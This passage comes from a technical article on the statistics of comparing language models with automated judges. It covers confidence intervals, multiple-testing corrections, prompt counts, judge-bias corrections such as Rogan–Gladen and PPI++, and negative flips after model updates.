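The fine-tuned 4B model ranks second with 6.091, 0.34 below the fine-tuned 27B model. The two models had no direct match, and the 27B model's only link to the rest of the table is its match with its own base. That match alone has an error of ±0.40, which is larger than the gap, so the order of first and second place could easily be reversed. The fine-tuned 9B model is third with 6.086, almost the same score as the 4B model.

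The problem extends beyond Jansen's study. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains that one error bar per model can't work for every comparison, because the measured difference between two similar models is much less noisy than the difference between either one and an unrelated model. A ranking should therefore give an interval for each difference readers are likely to care about.

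### Luck, and 15 chances to be lucky

For a win rate p without ties, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of prompts. With 61 wins out of 100, it is 4.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 51% to 71%. Under an exact test, two equally good models would split 100 prompts at least as unevenly as 61 to 39 about 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035), which is below the usual 5% threshold. The company's 64% has an interval of about 55% to 73%. None of these figures accounts for the judge's errors.

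The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For Jansen's 98 wins it gives an interval of 95.3% to 100.7%, but a win rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 93.0% to 99.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that, with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

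The Bayesian method initially treats every win rate as equally likely. After the results come in, the win rate has a Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses) distribution. For 61 wins and 39 losses, this gives a 98.6% probability that the true win rate is above 50%. This probability is easier to act on than a p-value, but it reflects the judge's preferences rather than customers'.

Jansen ran 15 tests and marked 13 results as significant without correcting for the number of tests. If no two models differed, 15 independent tests at the 5% level could still produce at least one false alarm up to 54% of the time. The fate of the 61% result depends on the correction:

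| Correction | Significant results that survive | Does the 61% result survive? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | Yes |
| Bonferroni (divides the 5% threshold by 15) | 10 | No |
| Holm (relaxes the threshold after each success) | 11 | No |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results) | 13 | Yes |

Whether a result passes correction also depends on which tests are counted. If Jansen had announced in advance that only the five same-size comparisons mattered, the 61% result would have passed Holm's correction. A company needs no correction when it compares one new version with one old version, but it does when it tries several versions, judges or groups of prompts and then reports whichever looked best. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes such corrections.

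### How many prompts are enough

A company can work out how many prompts it needs before it starts. The *power* of a test is the chance that it gives a significant result when a real difference exists. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts is roughly:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 prompts. The next table adds Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figures for a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and so needs fewer prompts. The win rates exclude ties.

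| True win rate | Two-sided, no ties | One-sided, no ties | One-sided, 39% ties | One-sided, 55% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 194 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 85 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 47 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

In the study, a "tie" is a prompt on which two models get the same verdict against a shared anchor. Ties occurred on 39% of prompts with the most informative anchor and on 55% with o3 as the anchor. With either anchor, the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0 are too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably. Ties in a direct comparison increase the number of prompts needed in the same way.

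With about 100 examples, the number Google recommends for AutoSxS, a two-sided test would detect a true win rate of 55% only about 13% of the time. Significance requires at least 61 wins in 100 untied verdicts, so any test that detected the improvement would overstate the win rate by at least six points. A company that runs many small tests and counts only the significant results will overestimate how fast its models are improving.

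### Pairing scores by prompt

A pairwise verdict already compares two answers to the same prompt. An evaluator who has separate marks should subtract them prompt by prompt, then calculate the standard error from those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reason:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If both models tend to score low on the same prompts, their scores have a positive covariance, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes the variation they share. In Miller's example, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5. Miller says that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives a reduction of half, to 1/12. With this correction, detecting a three-point difference takes about 730 questions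 rather than Miller's 969.

Pairing is especially valuable when the two models are closely related. Wang used the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated didn't show which run was better. Pairing the results by task put one run ahead by 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

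### Several answers to each prompt

Averaging helped because a model's answers to the same prompt vary from one attempt to the next. In a case Miller works through, where answers are right or wrong and difficulty is evenly spread, collecting two answers per question reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. Collecting more can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions happened to be in the test. The evaluator should average the scores for each prompt first, since a hundred prompts with ten answers each still count as 100 observations, not 1,000.

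Lowering the temperature also makes answers vary less, but Miller advises against doing it for this reason. At temperature zero, a model always gives the answer it favors, even if only slightly, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions, which sampling more answers per question can't reduce.

Repeated answers can also reveal large differences behind an apparent tie. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench. In a single run, the judge preferred GPT-4o mini on 41 questions. After 50 runs per question, GPT-4o mini had more than a 75% chance of winning on 23 questions, and GPT-4.1 nano was similarly likely to win on about 20 others. A company whose customers mostly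 ask one of these kinds of question shouldn't treat the two models as interchangeable.

### Prompts that come from the same source

A hundred prompts may contain much less information than the number suggests. If the company took 20 complaints and worded each in five ways, a model that handles one complaint well will probably win on most of its five versions. With m prompts from each source, and a correlation ρ between scores from the same source, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

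design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the 100 prompts are equivalent to about 56 independent ones. The interval around a 61% win rate widens from 51–71% to 48–74%, and the model's lead is no longer significant.

The correlation differs greatly between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small Qwen model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

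The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where related tasks come from the same code repository. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Both results describe one model's score at a time, and the correlation may be lower for wins and losses, since a hard template is often hard for both models.

*Clustered standard errors* correct for this by measuring how strongly scores from the same source are correlated. Miller found that they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. But they need many sources to work. Qiu tested a similar method, which estimates the error by resampling whole sources. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all the tasks came from one repository. Qiu recommends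 estimating the correlation from earlier results instead, which the company could do using its comparisons of previous versions.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that models can be placed in a single order of strength, which isn't always true. For example, three assistants, A, B and C, might answer equal numbers of questions about billing, deliveries and returns. On billing the order from best to worst is A, B, C. On deliveries it is B, C, A, and on returns it is C, A, B. A beats B on two thirds of the questions, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. Every verdict is reasonable, but a Bradley–Terry fit gives the three assistants equal strengths and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

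A judge's preferences can also be inconsistent on a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for prompts on which a judge's preferences between pairs of models couldn't be combined into a ranking of all three. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and 8% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of prompts, whether or not the models were close. Position bias explained some of the inconsistency, but some remained even where the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applied different criteria to different pairs.

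*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that such contradictions are common and worse with weaker judges. Measured rates vary widely. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Zarei and colleagues found far fewer contradictions, but only after removing every verdict that depended on the order of the answers. Definitions also differ, as *TrustJudge* (2025) includes cases in which A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

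Averaging over many prompts removes most of these contradictions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

Small inconsistencies like this can change a ranking that relies on one baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Some of these changes are probably luck, because AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are too few to separate models whose win rates differ by a point or two. Jansen's table shows a similar reversal, in which the fine-tuned 9B model beats the 27B base more often than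 the 4B model does (53 wins to 49) but beats the 9B base less often (79 to 81). Chance could explain either gap.

Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results avoids dependence on one baseline. In Xu and colleagues' test, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% after correcting for answer length. The gain is small for the number of comparisons required, since 20 models make 190 pairs. A tournament that matches each new model with opponents near its estimated strength produced almost the same ranking. It needs about five comparisons, instead of 19, to place a model on a leaderboard of 20.

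### Stopping early and choosing the prompts

If an evaluator checks the result after every verdict and stops as soon as it is significant, an ordinary test will give far more than 5% false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to look significant. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called an *e-process*, which stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

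The method resembles a series of bets. Each model starts with an evidence score of 1. With a moderate bet, the evaluator multiplies the winner's score by 1.2 and the loser's by 0.8 after each verdict. The evaluator stops when either score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of choosing the worse model at or below 5%. After 61 wins and 39 losses, the leading model's score would be about 11, so the evaluator would continue, even though the result would be significant under an ordinary test.

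Early stopping saves the most verdicts when one model is much better than the other. With the best bet size, reaching 20 takes about 23 verdicts on average if a model's true win rate is 75%, and about 600 if it is 55%.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose prompts that are likely to separate the two models. A language model reads the prompts and earlier results and predicts which model people will prefer on each prompt. The evaluator then samples the more informative prompts more often and weights each verdict to correct for the uneven sampling. Bad predictions can waste judgments, but they don't raise the chance of choosing the wrong model.

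Choosing prompts instead of selecting them at random helped only modestly. On three preference datasets, it needed fewer judgments than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from a method with no benefit. Choosing the prompts whose outcomes were hardest to predict did worse than random selection, needing fewer judgments in only 12% to 38% of trials.

The larger savings came from stopping early and from sorting the models, which avoids comparing most pairs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ranked between 17 and 46 models using 7% to 22% of the available judgments. On the largest set, their best ranking from this reduced data agreed with 61.0% of the preferences, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the data. No ranking could have agreed with every pairwise winner, because the data contained many cycles in which A beat B, B beat C,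 and C beat A. A company with only two models would save much less because it has nothing to sort.

Kher and colleagues apply a similar idea to repeated answers, using each new attempt on the prompt whose outcome is most uncertain. On MT-Bench, this more than halved the number of answers needed to estimate how many questions one model reliably wins. In a simulated comparison of two systems, the method identified the better one in 84% of runs, compared with 73% when attempts were divided equally among prompts.

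These methods find the better model quickly but may leave the size of its lead uncertain. If the new version costs more to run, the company also needs to know whether the new version's true win rate is closer to 55% or 75%, and a test that stops after two dozen verdicts is too short to distinguish between the two.

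## Correcting the win rate for the judge's errors

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce a judge's bias. If people prefer the fine-tuned model on half of all prompts but the judge gives it a win rate of 60%, a test on 10,000 prompts produces a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 61%, which excludes the true win rate of 50%.

To measure this error, the company needs human verdicts on some of the answer pairs that the judge evaluates. The pairs with verdicts from both people and the judge form a *calibration set*.

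### Sensitivity, specificity and the raw win rate

Let θ be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the fine-tuned model's answer. If the judge must always pick a winner, two numbers describe its errors. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is how often it picks the fine-tuned answer when people prefer that answer. Its *specificity*, q₀, is how often it picks the base model's answer when people prefer that one. *Youden's J* combines them:

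J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J is 1 for a judge that always matches people and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with people's preferences.

The judge's win rate, p, is the sum of its correct and incorrect verdicts for the fine-tuned model. People prefer the fine-tuned answer on a share θ of the prompts, and the judge agrees on q₁ of those. On the other prompts, the judge wrongly picks the fine-tuned answer 1 − q₀ of the time:

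p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If people prefer each model half the time, the judge's win rate for the fine-tuned model is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%.

The size and direction of the error depend on the true win rate, θ. If θ is 75%, this judge's two kinds of error cancel and the measured win rate is correct. The measured win rate is too high when θ is below 75% and too low when θ is above it. For example, it is 84% when θ is 90%.

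A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 would have reported the correct 50%. Equal error rates pull every win rate toward 50% but can't change which model is ahead. When the models are equally good, both judges agree with people on 80% of prompts, so the agreement rate doesn't show which judge is biased. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 80% agreement can misstate a win rate by up to 20 points in either direction.

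A useless judge can have high agreement with people when one model wins most of the time, as often happens when the base model is only pretrained. Suppose people prefer the fine-tuned model on 90% of prompts, and the judge picks it on a random 90% of prompts. The judge agrees with people on 82% of prompts and reports the right win rate, but its J is 0, and it would report the same 90% for a much worse model.

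### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same method works for win rates. Rearranging the formula above gives p = θ × J + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

Suppose the company runs a larger test on 1,000 new prompts, with no ties allowed, and has people judge 200 of them chosen at random. People prefer the new model on 100 and the old model on the other 100. The judge agrees on 90 of the first group and 70 of the second, so q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and J is 0.6. On the remaining 800 prompts, the judge prefers the new model 64% of the time. The corrected win rate is (0.64 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or about 57%.

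The company knows q₁ and q₀ only roughly, because it estimated each from 100 pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore use a variance that includes the uncertainty in both:

variance of θ = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of prompts that only the judge scored, m₀ is the number of labelled pairs on which people preferred the old model, and m₁ is the number on which they preferred the new one. For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group before calculating the error rates.

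The company's corrected win rate is 57% plus or minus about 10 points, so the new model could be better or worse than the old one. Before the correction, it was 64% plus or minus 3 points. Collecting more judge verdicts would help little, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 8.5 points. A worse judge would have a smaller J, which would widen the interval because the standard error is divided by J.

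The 200 human verdicts alone would give a margin of error of only 7 points. With this judge, the company would do better to ignore the 800 automated verdicts than to use them in a Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true win rate is 50%, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be more precise than the human labels alone.

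None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on the task.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 human labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide with their example judge. That figure is for a raw score of 30%, which implies a true score near zero. For a true win rate of 50%, the variance formula gives about 640 human labels for the same width, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Without the judge, about 385 human labels would be enough.

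Dividing the labels well can reduce the number needed. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, then collect more examples of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. This is harder when comparing two apologies than when marking answers right or wrong, because the company can't tell which apology people prefer until people have labelled the pair.

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated six models' win rates against randomly chosen opponents, using 10% of the labelled pairs for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average error for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

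The correction didn't always improve the ranking. The table shows how often the estimated order of all six models exactly matched the order from human votes.

| Judge | Share of labelled pairs used for calibration | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

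GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already gave nearly the right order, so correcting them with a small calibration set mostly added noise. A larger calibration set made the correction worthwhile.

Ties complicate the correction because the evaluator needs a three-by-three table showing how often the judge gives each verdict (win, loss or tie) for each human verdict. Lee and colleagues show how to use such a table, but the evaluator must have enough labelled examples of each human verdict to fill it in.

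### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced an improved version that adjusts how much weight the judge gets. For a win rate, it has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the test prompts, have people judge those pairs, and calculate the human win rate. In the company's test, this is 50%.
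2. Calculate the judge's win rate on the same pairs. The judge picked the new model 90 times correctly and 30 times incorrectly, so this is 120 out of 200, or 60%.
3. Calculate the judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts, which is 64%.
4. Adjust the human win rate by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two win rates.

estimate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts − judge's win rate on labelled prompts)

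The judge chose the new model slightly more often on the unlabelled prompts than on the labelled ones. This suggests that the labelled sample was, by chance, slightly unfavorable to the new model. The judge's general bias toward the new model affects both win rates, so it cancels in the difference between them.

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's:

λ = covariance of the human and judge verdicts / [ (1 + m/n) × variance of the judge verdicts ]

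Here m is the number of labelled prompts and n the number of unlabelled ones. In the company's test, the covariance is 0.15, the variance is 0.24 and m/n is 0.25, so λ is 0.5. The estimate is 50% + 0.5 × (64% − 60%) = 52%.

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 800 prompts | 64% | ±3 points |
| Human labels alone, 200 prompts | 50% | ±7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 57% | ±10 points |
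| PPI (λ fixed at 1) | 54% | ±7 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.5) | 52% | ±6 points |

The judge-only estimate has the smallest margin of error only because that margin leaves out the judge's bias. With PPI++, the 200 human labels are about as informative as 286 would be without the judge. If the judge had been useless, λ would have been close to 0 and the company's estimate would have been nearly the same as one from its human labels alone. PPI++ is therefore essentially never worse than using only the human labels, as long as the calibration set is large enough.

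The two corrected estimates differ because the Rogan–Gladen correction counts the judge's extra four points on the unlabelled prompts as a real difference and divides it by J. PPI++ relies on the assumption that both sets of prompts came from the same source, so the difference is probably due to chance. That assumption holds here because the company drew the 200 prompts at random from the 1,000.

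Prediction-powered inference (PPI) would fail if the labels came from last year's prompts. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fixing the true score at 50% on the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% on the labelled calibration data. PPI was biased whenever the two scores differed, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed accurate. But the simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity the same in both datasets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both rates could change if the new answers differ in length or style, as they often do after fine-tuning.

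One possible remedy is to estimate separate error rates for short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate from the start and can let them vary between kinds of output. If the rates vary by group, each group needs its own labels.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists another assumption, that the model making the predictions is independent of the data used for the correction. The company therefore shouldn't use the same 200 labels both to improve its judge's instructions and to measure the judge's errors.

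When the labelled and unlabelled prompts come from the same source, PPI++ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even ordinary PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. For win-or-loss verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve.

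They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used 10% of them for calibration. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, intervals based on the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

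The judges were poor, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. The usual formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the automated verdicts apparently saved no human work. PPI++ kept the judges' bias from distorting the result, but it couldn't make up for how little information their verdicts contained.

Rogan–Gladen is useful mainly because it can save human labels when a company tests many models. If the judge errs at the same rates on every model, the company can measure q₁ and q₀ once and reuse them. PPI++ generally needs new human labels for each comparison.

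### When a correction makes the result worse

Reusing a judge's error rates can be dangerous. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels, so Fiedler knew the true difference in accuracy between the models.

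A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared Rogan–Gladen correction, Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a company might when comparing a new model with its existing one. PPI++ used labels for both models' answers on half as many questions, so both methods used the same number of labels.

The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's. A positive number means that Gemma was better.

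| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
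| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 / 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 / 0.49 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | +0.010 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 / 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 / 0.43 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.055 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but both judges' raw verdicts put it more than 11 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 22 to 33 points. The 95% intervals for these estimates all excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident, wrongly, that Qwen was better.

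The judges made different errors on the two models. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction used the 99% rate for both models, so it counted Gemma's rejected correct answers as wrong. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

A shared correction can't repair a result that points the wrong way. When both models share the same error rates, the correction for q₀ cancels and leaves:

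corrected difference = raw difference / J

For any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, J is between 0 and 1, so dividing the difference by J makes it larger in magnitude but never changes its sign. For Mistral Large in biology, −0.127 / 0.38 is about −0.33. Fiedler shows that PPI++ has the same problem if it relies on labels from only one of the models, because it then becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen.

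Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident wrong answer in biology, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from −0.635 to +0.528. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 14 points, nearly three times the true figure. Doubling the number of labels barely changed this estimate and narrowed the intervals, which excluded the true difference. Both judges gave almost the same PPI++ estimate, which suggests that the labelled questions happened to favor Gemma. With such poor judges, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, so an unrepresentative sample of labelled questions skews its estimate.

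Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is J for each model, because a low J makes corrected estimates unstable. The second is the difference between the two models' J values, with a confidence interval. In biology, the intervals for this difference were −0.46 to −0.13 and −0.51 to −0.19. Both exclude zero, which is clear evidence against using the same judge error rates for both models.

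A shared correction can still be wrong when the second check passes. In mathematics, the intervals for the gap included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a significant lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. An uncorrected comparison can also be accurate by chance. In law, Mistral Large estimated the difference between the models almost perfectly, but it put both models' accuracy at about 70% when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

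These results are a good reason to label both models' answers. The second check already requires these labels, so sharing a correction saves much less labelling than it otherwise would. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction and came closer to the true difference in seven of the eight rows. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and making weaker claims when these are poor instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

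Fiedler's judges marked each answer separately, and the two models, Gemma and Qwen, had different architectures, so applying the findings to a fine-tuned model and its base is an inference. A fine-tuned model shares most of its knowledge with its base, so a judge's errors on the two may be more alike than its errors on Gemma and Qwen. But fine-tuning changes style, which judges respond to, so the company shouldn't assume that error rates measured on the base model apply to the fine-tuned one.

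In a pairwise test, each human verdict covers both models' answers, and the judge has one J for the pair. The equivalent mistake would be to reuse error rates from an earlier comparison. This looks risky in Chen and colleagues' data, where GPT-5.2's estimated J was 0.46 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it was Qwen3. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 labels, so some of the difference may be chance.

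### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels are expensive, so a company will want to know how many the judge can replace. Dorner and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. With unlimited judge verdicts, the most that an unbiased method can gain from each human label is:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the true win rate is 50% and the judge's two error rates are equal, ρ equals J. In that case, 100 human labels combined with a judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs are at most as informative as 119 human labels alone. The maximum is 156 at 80% agreement and 278 at 90%. Two people often agree on only about two thirds of pairs, so it may be hard to get a judge to 80% agreement with one person's verdicts. Having several people label each pair would make the human verdicts less noisy, but it costs more.

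The main result in Dorner and colleagues' paper is a limit on how much a judge can help in testing models at least as good as itself. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluator who needs 1,000 labels without a judge would need at least 500 with one.

The researchers checked the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. With win-or-loss verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 never doubled the value of expert labels, though it came close for some models. The gain was often much smaller on MMLU.

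The twofold limit doesn't strictly apply to many comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base. For a win rate, the limit requires that the judge agree with people no more often than the fine-tuned model wins. A judge with 80% agreement doesn't meet this condition when the fine-tuned model wins 57% of the time. The correlation formula still applies, and with the company's judge it gives a maximum gain of 1.6.

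Dorner and colleagues acknowledge other ways around the limit. Judging may be much easier than answering, as when a judge only has to notice that a reply promises an unauthorized refund. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from two to four. Sampling separately from different groups of prompts could also help, but they found it rarely raised the gain above two for the strongest models.

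The judge's probabilities carry more information than its verdicts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) criticizes Lee and colleagues' method for losing this information by reducing every judgment to yes or no. Dorner and colleagues tested probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and found that they consistently increased the gain. The gain rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which is somewhat weaker than the judge, but stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better.

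Measured savings in human labels have been modest. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used PPI++ to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers and found that it increased the effective number of human labels by about 50%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar gain with a language-model judge, where 100 labelled conversations gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 would have given without the judge. A company could reasonably plan to use about a third fewer human labels, and to save more only if its judge proves unusually accurate.

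*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate a new model before it has any human labels. The method measures how far the judge's win rates differed from human ones for earlier models, then uses those errors to put an interval around the new model's win rate. The paper tests it on 280,737 Arena comparisons among 74 models. The method requires the judge's error on the new model to resemble its errors on the old ones, which is doubtful if the developer trained the new model to score well with that judge. A company with only two or three earlier versions would also have too few past errors to learn from.

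## Losses that an average gain can hide

Suppose 100 of the company's test prompts have answers it can check, such as how many days a customer has to return a coat. The base model gets 70 right and the fine-tuned model gets 76. The fine-tuned model corrects 14 of the base model's mistakes but gets 8 prompts wrong that the base model gets right, so the six-point rise comes from 22 changed results. Both models are right on 62 prompts and wrong on 16.

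Each of those 8 prompts is a *negative flip*. Researchers report the negative flip rate in two ways:

- As a share of all prompts, it is 8 / 100, or 8%.
- As a share of the prompts that the old model got right, it is 8 / 70, or about 11.4%.

The second figure can be several times the first when the old model was weak, so a published rate means little without its denominator.

Users are likely to notice the 8 losses more than the 14 gains. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020), an early study of the problem in image classifiers, gives the example of photo software that starts mislabelling old photos after an update. Each new mistake feels like a step backward, even if total errors have fallen. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) adds that people build a mental model of what a system can do and have to revise it when the system changes. A customer-service agent who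 has learned to trust the assistant on returns may stop checking those answers and pass the new mistakes on to customers. The same agent may not notice the gains, because they are on questions the agent had learned not to ask.

### Flips that happen by chance

Some flips would occur even if training had changed nothing important. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet their results differed on 10.4% of images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one classifier with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% without improving accuracy.

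Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same effect in BERT, an early language model, when they fine-tuned it repeatedly on the same data and changed only the random seed. The paper's text reports negative flips on up to 3.56% of all examples, but its tables contain higher figures. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, the rate was 4.17% while average accuracy stayed at 86.03%. On RTE, which has only about 300 test examples, the rate was 11.43%, although average accuracy also fell by four points.

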